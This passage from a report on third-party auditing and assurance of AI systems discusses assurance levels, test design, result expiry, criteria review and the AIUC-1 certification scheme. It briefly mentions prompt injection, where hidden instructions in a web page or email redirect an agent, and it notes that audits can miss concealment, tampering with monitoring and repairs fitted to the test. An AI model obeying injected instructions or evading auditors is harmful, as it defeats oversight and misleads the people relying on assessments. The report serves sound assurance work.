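*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume significant investment.

| Level | Access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss | Cost and readiness |
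|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
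| AAL-3, "high" | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, several audit teams, unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

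They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The name "limited assurance" for AAL-1 is easily confused with the same term in ISAE 3000, whose two levels concern the risk of a wrong conclusion about one particular claim. BABL AI gave reasonable assurance, the higher ISAE 3000 level, on Eightfold's bias figures with far less access than AAL-3 requires. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

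Moving up the AAL scale also increases both how thoroughly auditors check and how much of the company they examine. An employer buying one hiring tool might want a very thorough check of that tool and have no interest in the vendor's other products, so a criterion should specify depth and scope separately. Every level depends on criteria, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced accepted, sufficiently detailed ones for frontier AI.

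There are serious objections to deep access. Even AAL-1 could cost a small vendor more than it earns from a hospital contract. Companies also worry that access will expose their secrets. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An assessor who works for several developers may also carry knowledge from one to another. OpenAI has said it will review its conditions for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

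Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving assessors temporary accounts and using confidentiality agreements. But some of the technical solutions are unproven at full scale. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested secure evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues themselves call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

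These objections are strongest against white-box access, which most product claims do not need. The claim about hospital summaries, for example, requires logs and patient records, which raise privacy problems but reveal very little about how the developer built the model.

### Who runs the tests

The assessor can run its own tests or check the company's. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes several ways to check a company's tests. Rerunning a test can expose a bug in its scoring code, but a badly designed test will give the same misleading result twice. Reviewing the design can reveal, for instance, that a hacking exercise mainly measures skill at puzzles, but it won't reveal faults that appear only when the test runs. The assessor can also check whether the company's conclusions follow from its results.

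Assessors who run their own tests may find problems the company never looked for. But if their results differ from the company's, someone has to work out whether the system or the test method caused the difference.

For most claims, it seems best for the company to run the main test and for the assessor to rerun part of it and add some new cases. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a limit. Assessors should also rerun a random selection, since a company can guess which results will attract attention.

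Checking a small part of a large test reveals little about rare errors. If an assessor rereads 300 of the 30,000 summaries and finds no errors that the company's physicians missed, the rate of missed errors could still be as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit. Planting known errors for the physicians to find is a better test of their work.

### Records, test data and refusals

Another assessor should be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends keeping every input and output, including those of any AI scorer, along with the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the exact version of the test code. Evaluators should also label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test. These labels make it harder for a company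 to run a test ten times and present the best attempt as the only one.

Repeating a result exactly is often impossible, because a model's answers can vary even on the setting meant to minimize randomness. The criterion should therefore state how much results may differ between runs.

The final test also needs questions that nobody used to improve the system. The network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes is adjusting prompts on the same questions that later produce the reported score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. An insurer with 1,000 questions might then have only 200 for the final test, and a score of 93% would have a 95% lower bound of about 90%, instead of 91.7% with all 1,000. With a small set, it makes more sense to adjust less and keep a larger share of the questions for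 the final test.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when the assessor sends them through the company's service. NIST avoids this problem in its new AI testing programme by running models on hidden data in a closed environment. Elsewhere, the company can promise not to view, keep or train on the questions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests comparing a system's scores on published and unpublished questions to detect contamination.

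If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should make "adverse inferences", and they cite ISA 705, a standard for financial audits. But ISA 705 is milder. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only if the evidence shows that the accounts are materially wrong.

A criterion can specify in advance how to count missing evidence. Suppose an assessor requests 1,000 random answers from an insurer's chatbot, the insurer withholds 40, and 893 of the other 960 are correct. The chatbot scores 93% on the answers the assessor saw, but 89.3% if withheld answers count as wrong, so it fails if it needed 90%. Under this rule, the insurer gains nothing by hiding bad answers. The rule would be harsh if a privacy law were the reason for withholding them, so the insurer should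 first have the chance to remove names or show the answers on its own premises. If the insurer refuses something that can't be counted, such as an interview, the assessor should narrow or withhold the conclusion and disclose the refusal.

### When a result stops applying

A product's name does not identify which version an assessor tested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors received both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. A finding about an early version may not hold for the product that customers use.

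The report also has to identify more than the model's version number, because people use whole systems, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) emphasises. It has to identify the model and its host, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters, the tools, the settings and any documents the system searches. The host matters because some hosts compress a model or limit how much text it can take in.

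The criterion should then list the changes that void the result. For the insurer's chatbot, the list might be as follows.

| What changes | Example | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces or compresses the model | It lapses until a full retest |
| Prompt | The insurer tells the chatbot to keep answers under 50 words | It lapses until a retest on new questions; correcting a spelling mistake needs only a log entry |
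| Tools | The chatbot gains the power to change a customer's address | It does not cover the new function, and the assessor checks that answers have not got worse |
| Data | The insurer issues new policy terms | It lapses for those policies until the assessor updates the correct answers and retests |
| Users | The insurer opens the chatbot to businesses | It does not cover business customers |

Brundage and colleagues note that experts have not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. A list like this one therefore depends partly on judgement, but without it the company would decide which of its own changes were minor.

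An expiry date protects against changes nobody noticed. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving things such as management practices once or twice a year, new releases when they happen, and everyday behaviour continuously. A result for the chatbot might expire after six months, while one for a passport gate with fixed software could probably last longer.

Between assessments, the insurer could have staff grade 200 random answers a month and raise an alarm if 22 or more are wrong. If the chatbot is still 93% accurate, staff will raise a false alarm about one month in 40. If accuracy falls to 85%, they have a 96% chance of noticing in the first month. If it falls only to 90%, the chance is 35% in the first month and 73% within three months.

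The same check would be almost useless for severe hallucinations. If their rate rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 summaries to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 200 summaries would still have an 82% chance of containing none. The hospital would do better to watch for software changes, milder errors and corrections by nurses. At AAL-2, auditors also develop a statistical signature of the model to confirm that the company is using the model they audited.

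### A chatbot whose model changes

Suppose an assessor reports on 1 March that an insurer's chatbot answered 930 of 1,000 questions correctly. The criterion requires a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 91%, and the chatbot passes with a bound of 91.7%. On 10 May the supplier replaces the underlying model, while the insurer changes nothing and the chatbot keeps its name.

The insurer can still truthfully say that the chatbot passed in March with the old model, but it can't use the report to describe the chatbot customers now use. The insurer should stay on the old model until the retest if the supplier allows it. Otherwise, it should withdraw the accuracy claim on the day of the change.

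The assessor first gives the new model the original questions and compares its answers with those in the logs. The new model gets 935 right. It corrects 45 of the old errors but makes 40 new ones, 25 of them about flood cover. The old model answered 56 of the 60 flood questions correctly, while the new one answers 31. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, but customers who ask about floods now get a wrong answer about half the time.

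The assessor then uses 1,000 new questions for the verdict, because the supplier may have seen the originals. If the results are similar, the lower bound is about 92% and the chatbot passes. But if the criterion also requires at least 85% on each main type of cover, the chatbot fails. The insurer could respond by sending flood questions to its staff. That is another change to the system, so the assessor would have to check that the chatbot recognises those questions.

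### What the report has to disclose

Government AI institutes have reached some agreement on reporting. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, lists eight points on which the ten members of the International Network agree. Evaluators should state their objective in advance, make their methods repeatable in principle, fit the test settings to the purpose, and check the quality of results even when resources are short. They should also describe each evaluation separately, report uncertainty, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures. In a statement that month, NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary".

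The network's members had not settled how flexible report templates should be, what evaluators should keep secret, or how to test whole systems. None of the eight points covers how long a result remains valid. The network's next guidance will focus on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A confidence interval doesn't capture all uncertainty. In cybersecurity tests by the UK institute, giving models ten times the computing budget improved their performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on ability. The report should also cover tests that broke down, answers the assessor disqualified, and earlier attempts the system failed.

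Readers need to know which facts the assessor checked and which the company only asserted. In one evaluation, METR relied on OpenAI's statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. METR disclosed this, so readers can decide how much weight to give the statement. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

Assessors can reasonably withhold unpublished test questions and instructions for attacking a system. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary if the auditor confirms it is fair. The summary should still include the pass mark and any failed tests.

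For the insurer, the main disclosures could fit in one paragraph:

"We tested the chatbot on 1,000 new questions in English, with the model installed on 10 May. It answered 93% correctly (95% lower confidence bound 92%), but only about half of the questions on flood cover. We did not test other languages or phone calls. We drew the questions from customer logs supplied by the insurer, and could not confirm that the logs were complete. The insurer withheld 12 answers, which we counted as wrong. A software fault stopped an earlier run after 300 questions. The insurer paid for this work. The result expires on 10 November, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools, policy terms or type of customer changes."

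## Reviewing a criteria set before it is used

AIUC-1 is a set of more than 50 requirements for AI agents, written by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Its requirement on false output, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, reads: "Appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months." Suppose an insurer's chatbot invents policy terms in a third of its answers. The insurer could meet this requirement by hiring a testing firm every quarter, keeping the reports and tracking its repairs, even if the repairs achieved very little. A review of the criteria would have found this weakness before any company was certified against them.

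### A check for each characteristic

Almost any author would say their criteria have the five characteristics that ISAE 3000 requires. A reviewer can turn each characteristic into a check that the criteria might fail.

| Characteristic | Check | The criteria fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Show the intended users two mock reports, a pass and a fail | They would make the same decision either way |
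| Completeness | Invent a harmful system and apply the criteria to it | It passes |
| Reliability | Have two assessors judge the same system separately | They reach different verdicts |
| Neutrality | Recalculate the result under other reasonable wordings | The wording favours its author, with no better reason for choosing it |
| Understandability | Ask users to explain what a pass means | They mention things that the criteria don't cover |

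The reliability check needs real answers to grade. Suppose a draft criterion allows hallucinations in at most 8% of a chatbot's answers, and two assessors independently grade the same 200 answers. One finds hallucinations in 20 answers and the other in 12, with only 8 answers in common. Although they agree on 184 of the 200 answers (92%), the first reports a rate of 10% and fails the chatbot, while the second reports 6% and passes it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.46.

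The reviewer should then go through the 16 disputed answers. If an assessor misread a policy, the wording doesn't need to change. But if the two assessors disagree about whether giving last year's premium counts as a hallucination, the definition needs another sentence. The assessors should try the new wording on new answers, because they have already discussed the old ones.

Both assessors should first judge the same answers, so that nobody mistakes chance differences between samples for unclear wording in the criteria. A second round with separate samples is worthwhile because it also tests the sampling instructions.

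A reviewer can check completeness without software by trying to think of harmful systems that would meet every criterion. For example, a chatbot that answers every question with "Please see your policy document" never hallucinates. Neither does one that describes home insurance correctly but omits the exclusion for empty houses, so a customer could go abroad for three months believing the house is insured. Complaints and court cases are good sources of examples, because authors tend to imagine the failures they have already guarded against. For each harmful system that passes, the author can add a requirement or narrow the claim. No reviewer will think of every harmful system, but a serious search that finds none is some evidence of completeness.

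To see how a criterion can affect neutrality, suppose two companies each submit 1,000 chatbot answers. Company A's chatbot writes 10 statements per answer and makes 60 false statements, spread over 50 answers. Company B's writes 3 statements per answer and makes 36 false statements, each in a different answer. A has the higher share of answers containing a false statement (5% against 3.6%) but the lower share of false statements (0.6% against 1.2%). If A's engineer sits on the committee and proposes counting statements, that doesn't prove bad faith, but the other members should know that the choice decides which product looks better. Counting answers is probably the better choice here, because customers act on whole answers.

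### Drafting guidance from engineers

Engineers were writing checkable requirements for products long before anyone wrote them for AI, and ISO/IEC 17007 collects their advice. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, which summarises the 2009 edition, requirements should be precise enough for "accurate and uniform interpretation" and should be stated as results, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant. A test method should specify how to choose samples, what to record, which results to accept or reject, and how much uncertainty to allow. A reference to another document should include its date, because readers will otherwise assume that the latest version applies.

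Under the guidance, a standard that allows a company to use a different method from the one specified should also require a documented correlation between the results of the two. This would be useful for AI scorers, because a company that replaces human graders with a model would have to show how the model's scores relate to the human graders' scores.

An ISO/IEC guide (1994) warned against subjective phrases such as "of adequate strength". The EU's AI Act uses the same type of phrase when it refers to an "appropriate level" of accuracy.

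ISO uses "neutrality" differently from ISAE 3000. For ISO, a requirement is neutral if the maker, the buyer and an independent body could each check it, so a product requirement should not specify who tests the product. ISO also forbids its committees from making a product's conformity depend on a management system standard such as ISO 9001. Under the same rule, an ISO standard for chatbots could not require the chatbot's maker to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

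The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) separates requirements for the thing under assessment, methods for an activity such as a test, and rules for running the whole scheme. It lists claims among the things people can assess, which makes it a natural guide for technical claims about AI. The hallucination requirement in AIUC-1 is a rule for running the scheme, because it specifies who tests and how often but sets no requirement for the chatbot itself. AIUC doesn't have to follow ISO's advice, but the edition's final draft names industry associations and insurance organisations among its intended users.

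### What published sets require

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* quotes control A&A-02: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* includes the next control, A&A-03, which adds assessments "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". AIUC-1 requires safeguards that "prevent tool calls in AI systems from executing unauthorized actions", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A tool call is an agent's use of other software, for example to issue a refund.

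| Requirement | Control or behaviour? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, hallucination tests | Experts measure behaviour, but the company complies by having the test done | Every 3 months; no maximum rate |
| AIUC-1, safeguards on tool calls | Control | None |
| AI Controls Matrix, A&A-02 | Control | Once a year; "relevant standards" left open |
| AI Controls Matrix, A&A-03 | Control | "Significant" left open |

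Requirements of this kind are often reliable, since two assessors would rarely disagree about whether an audit took place in the past 12 months. But they are far from complete as criteria for a technical claim, because a chatbot could mislead customers even if the company commissioned an excellent audit of it every year.

Other sets come closer to covering how a system behaves but don't fix the level it must reach. Germany's AIC4 catalogue, published by the Federal Office for Information Security in 2021 for AI cloud services, covers performance, robustness and bias, but providers set their own performance levels. IDW PS 861, a 2023 standard from Germany's institute of auditors, explains how accountants should audit an AI system. It covers performance but sets no general limit on errors. Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist of processes with software that tests the model itself for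 fairness and robustness, but it has no general pass mark. An assessor who uses any of these sets should apply the same five checks to the company's own threshold.

### Who writes, tests, certifies and insures under AIUC-1

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building the insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), AIUC insured ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, in February 2026 against data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, with backing from traditional insurers.

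Certification involves a second firm as auditor, and Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

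AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps them honest because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The show notes for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, likewise say that the tester has "skin in the game". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for compulsory liability insurance, arguing that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest and that insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments.

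Zeltser reports that Zack Korman takes a very different view, arguing that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, cautions that a single small company is behind the initiative.

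The insurance argument has some force, but less than its supporters suggest. Certificates bring in money now, while losses may take years to appear. Traditional insurers share the risk, so AIUC's exposure depends on contracts that buyers of certified products are unlikely to see. An insurer can also protect itself by raising premiums or limiting coverage, without making the test stricter. Insurance also pays only for losses that somebody claims. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never find out, so the insurer has little financial reason to care about that error.

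AIUC revises the requirements every quarter, so the wording quoted here may already have changed. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says this keeps them up to date with AI capabilities, research and real incidents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. Quarterly revision is far faster than the six years that European standards take. But companies certified in January and in July may have met different requirements, so a certificate should state the version. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gives similar advice.

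Revising AIUC-1 every quarter also leaves outsiders little time to object. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on its SOC 2 revision for about eleven weeks, which is most of a quarter. Until AIUC can show a transparent due process, AIUC-1 does not count as established criteria, and an assessor has to check its suitability from scratch.

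The neutrality check also applies to the people who advise AIUC. Its consortium has more than 250 security leaders from large companies, who can speak for buyers but not necessarily for the people those buyers use the agents on. KPMG has obtained a certificate for one of its own AI systems and is joining the consortium, and AIUC's co-founder says this could lead to a broader assurance relationship. KPMG may well improve the requirements, but it could also end up auditing against criteria that it helped write and already meets.

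In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. It covers more topics than SOC 2 alone, which omits agent-specific risks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or an email. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The claim to be comprehensive is a reason to run the completeness check, because the insurer's chatbot could still pass if neither set of criteria limits how often it may be wrong.

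AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board is more specific than its hallucination requirement. It suggests that evidence for a high-risk system could include the test method, acceptance criteria and limitations. For an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, it describes a test that attempts forbidden actions and a report that records the acceptance criteria, the findings and any retest. The bank that deploys the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

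The podcast's show notes also say that an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't, which implies some pass mark. If AIUC applies a pass mark to hallucinations too, the published requirement should include it so that buyers can see it.

### A framework that its authors tried out

Few authors test their criteria. Earlier research by Kuehnert and colleagues found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence that they work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance framework and some early tests of it. The Carnegie Mellon University team, whose funders include NIST and the audit firm PwC, presented the paper at FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability.

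An assessor first identifies the people with a stake in a system, from executives to the communities it affects. The assessor then interviews them about each stage of the system's life and collects data, code and documents. A "maturity matrix" divides every stage into subcategories. For each subcategory, the assessor rates the process and the outcome separately on four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.

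These ratings lead to one of four grades for the whole system:

1. The assessor did not get enough access.
2. The system does not meet baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

In the matrix, the "basic" level is the baseline and the two levels above it are best practice. All subcategories count equally, and an appendix sets out the rules for the final grade. Equal weighting can hide a serious weakness in any scheme. If 19 subcategories get 4 points and testing gets 1, the average is 3.85, which looks excellent even though nobody has tested the system properly. A reviewer should run a case like this through any rating scheme's rules before trusting its grades.

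Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed 4 people about the tagging tool and 7 about the housing tool, revising the framework as they went.

They found problems that no error rate would have revealed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of the designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what both teams knew, which is a good reason to assess systems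 early.

The team also interviewed six experts in AI auditing and governance after a 10-minute presentation of the framework. Most considered it sound and usable, though one repeatedly called it too high-level. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

These results support the interview part of the framework much better than the ratings. In the two trials, the researchers did not collect the systems' underlying data, the models' performance records or documentation, so they could not properly test the outcome ratings. Two of the researchers compared their coding of three interview transcripts and found substantial agreement, but this tested their interview analysis, not the ratings. Three of the six experts expected errors from assessors' skills, inconsistent judgments or unclear information needs.

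The wording gives some reason to share that concern. In the published example on how an AI system fits into a business, the intermediate and industry-leading levels for process begin with the same sentence. The only difference is that the intermediate level adds that there is "some room for improvement", and two assessors could easily disagree about whether that applies. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and recommend longer studies. A simple next step would be to have two assessors rate the same system separately.

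### Building to the test

Once companies know a test, some will improve their score without improving the product. Volkswagen deliberately installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI companies can do something similar without meaning to cheat.

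An AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC first helps the company find gaps and then helps it fix them. This may well make agents safer, but because AIUC also runs the technical tests, it partly judges its own advice. Accountants call this a self-review threat and restrict it in audits.

Suppose an agent fails 40 of 1,000 simulated attacks during preparation, and the company blocks those 40. A retest with the same attacks finds no failures, which would normally suggest a failure rate below 0.3%. With 1,000 new attacks of the same types, the agent fails 30. The failure rate therefore fell only from 4% to 3%, and the rest of the apparent improvement came from fitting the repairs to the test.

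A criterion should require new test cases after every round of repairs, chosen by people who did not help with the repairs. The report should give the results on old and new cases side by side. A large gap between them is evidence that the repairs were fitted to the old cases, whether or not the company intended this. Revising the test every quarter helps because companies have less time to learn it, but only if AIUC changes the cases as well as the wording.

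Companies can also meet some criteria with documentation alone. Zeltser notes that this is true of some of the safety and society controls in AIUC-1, and advises buyers to ask what testing was behind them. Kim and colleagues worry about "performative compliance" with their own framework, and suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would discourage it.

### Reading too much into a certificate

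Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. A certificate based on requirements like those above shows only that experts tested the agents for certain failures and that certain safeguards were in place. The agents may be very safe, but a reader would need the test results to know that.

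Auditors contribute to the problem. BSI, the British standards body, audits only the operational controls for AIUC-1, such as policies and processes. Its web page nevertheless says the certification helps companies to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". The complete certification does include attack tests, so the claim doesn't rest only on BSI's audit. But "enough" implies a threshold, and a bank would need a different threshold from a toy shop.

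Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. Zeltser also advises them to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

This puts all the work on buyers, most of whom will see a logo and never open the report. A better remedy is to print the limits on the certificate and require companies to repeat them in advertisements. For the insurer's chatbot, the certificate might read: "Independent experts tested version 4 for false answers in March 2026. The criteria set no maximum rate. Ask the company for the result." Companies would dislike that wording and might therefore ask AIUC to set a maximum rate.

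To apply the understandability check, the scheme's owner could show the certificate to 20 typical buyers and ask what they would now let the agent do without supervision. If half of them mention something that nobody tested, the certificate is misleading, even if the report behind it is accurate.

### A weak requirement rewritten

Like ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 covers products too varied for a single error rate. AIUC makes a similar point to the Financial Stability Board, advising against universal numerical thresholds for deciding which systems are material. But AIUC could keep the general requirement and add a complete criterion for each common use. ISO's *Statistical methods*, a standard on comparing results with limits, recommends describing unambiguously what is being tested and which characteristic is measured, and using a validated or standardised test procedure. A criterion for insurance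 chatbots could look like the following, in which the numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Criterion |
|---|---|
| System | One chatbot, identified by its model, host, prompt, filters, tools and policy documents |
| Property | Absence of hallucinations: statements about cover, prices, claims or deadlines that the customer's policy documents contradict or do not support |
| Measure | Share of answers that contain at least one hallucination |
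| Sample | 1,000 answers to questions that the policy documents can settle, which the assessor draws at random from complete logs of real use |
| Grading | Two insurance specialists with no ties to the company grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Threshold | 2% |
| Decision rule | Pass with 12 hallucinated answers or fewer, fail with 29 or more, otherwise undecided; only a pass allows the company to advertise one |
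| Second requirement | At least 85% of answers resolve the question and mention any exclusion that applies, with 95% confidence (about 870 of the 1,000) |
| Missing evidence | Answers that the company withholds count against it under both requirements |
| Retests | One per quarter, on new answers; the report lists every attempt |
| Expiry | After three months, or earlier if any part of the system changes |
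| Report | Both results with their uncertainty, a breakdown by type of cover, and a sentence on what the test left out |

The limits of 12 and 29 come from the binomial distribution. A chatbot that hallucinates in exactly 2% of its answers has about a 4% chance of producing 12 or fewer hallucinations in the sample, or about 7% over two attempts. One with a true rate of 1% has a 79% chance of passing the first time. At three minutes per answer, the two specialists need 100 hours a quarter. A large insurer can staff this itself, and a small one might share the work with others that use the same chatbot.

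Under this version, the chatbot that refers everyone to the policy document would fail the second requirement. The chatbot that omits the exclusion for empty houses would also fail if it often leaves out exclusions. But repeating the completeness check reveals a harmful system that still passes. All 12 of its hallucinated answers tell customers that they are insured when they are not, and the criterion counts these the same as 12 wrong answers about telephone hours. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, about 600 customers a month would get that false reassurance. The author could add a separate limit of 1 in 1,000 for false statements that a loss is covered, though the assessor would then need about 3,000 answers with no such statement.

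## Using the criteria within existing assurance systems

An insurer with a complete criterion for judging its chatbot still needs an assessor customers will believe. Customers have to know that the assessor is independent and saw enough evidence, and that someone would notice poor work. Accountants and engineers both have rules for this, but people who work on AI disagree about whether to use those rules or write new ones.

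### The argument for reuse

Brown, writing with Max Rizzuto, a technical auditor at BABL AI, argues for using the accountants' rules:

1. An audit works because an independent person compares a claim with evidence and gives an opinion. This is the same whether the claim concerns a balance sheet or a hiring model.
2. Accountants already have rules on independence, evidence and reports. ISAE 3000 covers the individual engagement, and a companion standard, ISQM 1, covers how the firm controls the quality of its work.
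3. These rules can work for algorithms, because the European Commission based its audits of online platforms on them.
4. Those audits lacked criteria for how algorithms behave. AI auditors also lack guidance on systems whose outputs vary from run to run, and few people have both assurance and technical skills.
5. Environmental, cybersecurity and sustainability auditors had similar gaps and filled them without replacing the framework.

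Brown concludes that new work should go into criteria, guidance and skills. Rewriting the profession's rules would waste time and could produce weaker ones.

This conclusion suits BABL AI, which sells audits under ISAE 3000 and a certification for AI auditors. BABL AI also lobbied the Commission to use ISAE 3000 for the platform audits, so Brown is partly judging BABL AI's own advice. However, the argument helps BABL AI's competitors, the large accounting firms, at least as much.

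A criterion can use version numbers and expiry dates to address the common objection that AI systems change too quickly to audit.

The second is true in the written rules, but somebody has to enforce them. Brown describes assessors as working "within a regulated professional infrastructure (ideally)". If a licensed accountant does careless work, a professional body can investigate and take away the licence. A firm of data scientists can also follow ISAE 3000 if it adopts ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the accountants', but often no outside body checks whether it has. The rules also let a company choose and pay its own assessor, which was the most serious worry about the platform audits.

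### What the two routes supply

The insurer could also use accredited testing, verification or certification under the engineers' rules, the ISO/IEC 17000 series. The table compares this option with assurance under the accountants' rules, either ISAE 3000 or the AICPA's attestation standards (Brown considers the two equivalent in substance).

| Need | Accountants' route | Engineers' route | What AI work has to add |
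|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Code of ethics; the assessor cannot be responsible for the system | Impartiality rules; a product certifier cannot act as the client's consultant | New test cases after any help with repairs |
| Oversight of the assessor | The firm's own quality system and, for accountants, professional bodies | A national accreditation body, which also watches the assessor at work | Inspectors who understand AI |
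| Evidence | The assessor decides what is enough | The test method or scheme prescribes most of it | Sample sizes, access to logs, rules for missing answers |
| Competence | The assessor can bring in experts | Accreditation covers named tests or products | People who can evaluate AI systems |
| Result | An opinion with an explanation | A test report, verification statement or certificate | Version, uncertainty and limits |
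| Afterwards | Nothing, until the next engagement | Certifiers can check again and suspend a certificate | A list of changes that void the result |

American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an "examination" and a limited assurance engagement a "review". State laws generally allow only licensed accounting firms to issue reports under the AICPA's standards, so an AI testing company would have to work with such a firm or find another way to provide assurance.

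Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories receive the same samples and compare their results. Accountants have no routine equivalent. An organiser could send 1,000 chatbot answers to five laboratories and ask each to count the hallucinations. If four laboratories found between 9 and 11 and the fifth found 19, the fifth would have to explain the difference before anyone relied on its reports. These tests would repeat the reliability check for draft criteria for as long as a criterion is in use.

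### One criterion on both routes

The insurance chatbot criterion from the previous section limits hallucinations to 2% of answers. The chatbot passes if two specialists find 12 or fewer hallucinated answers in a sample of 1,000. Suppose they find 10, and the chatbot also meets the separate requirement for useful answers.

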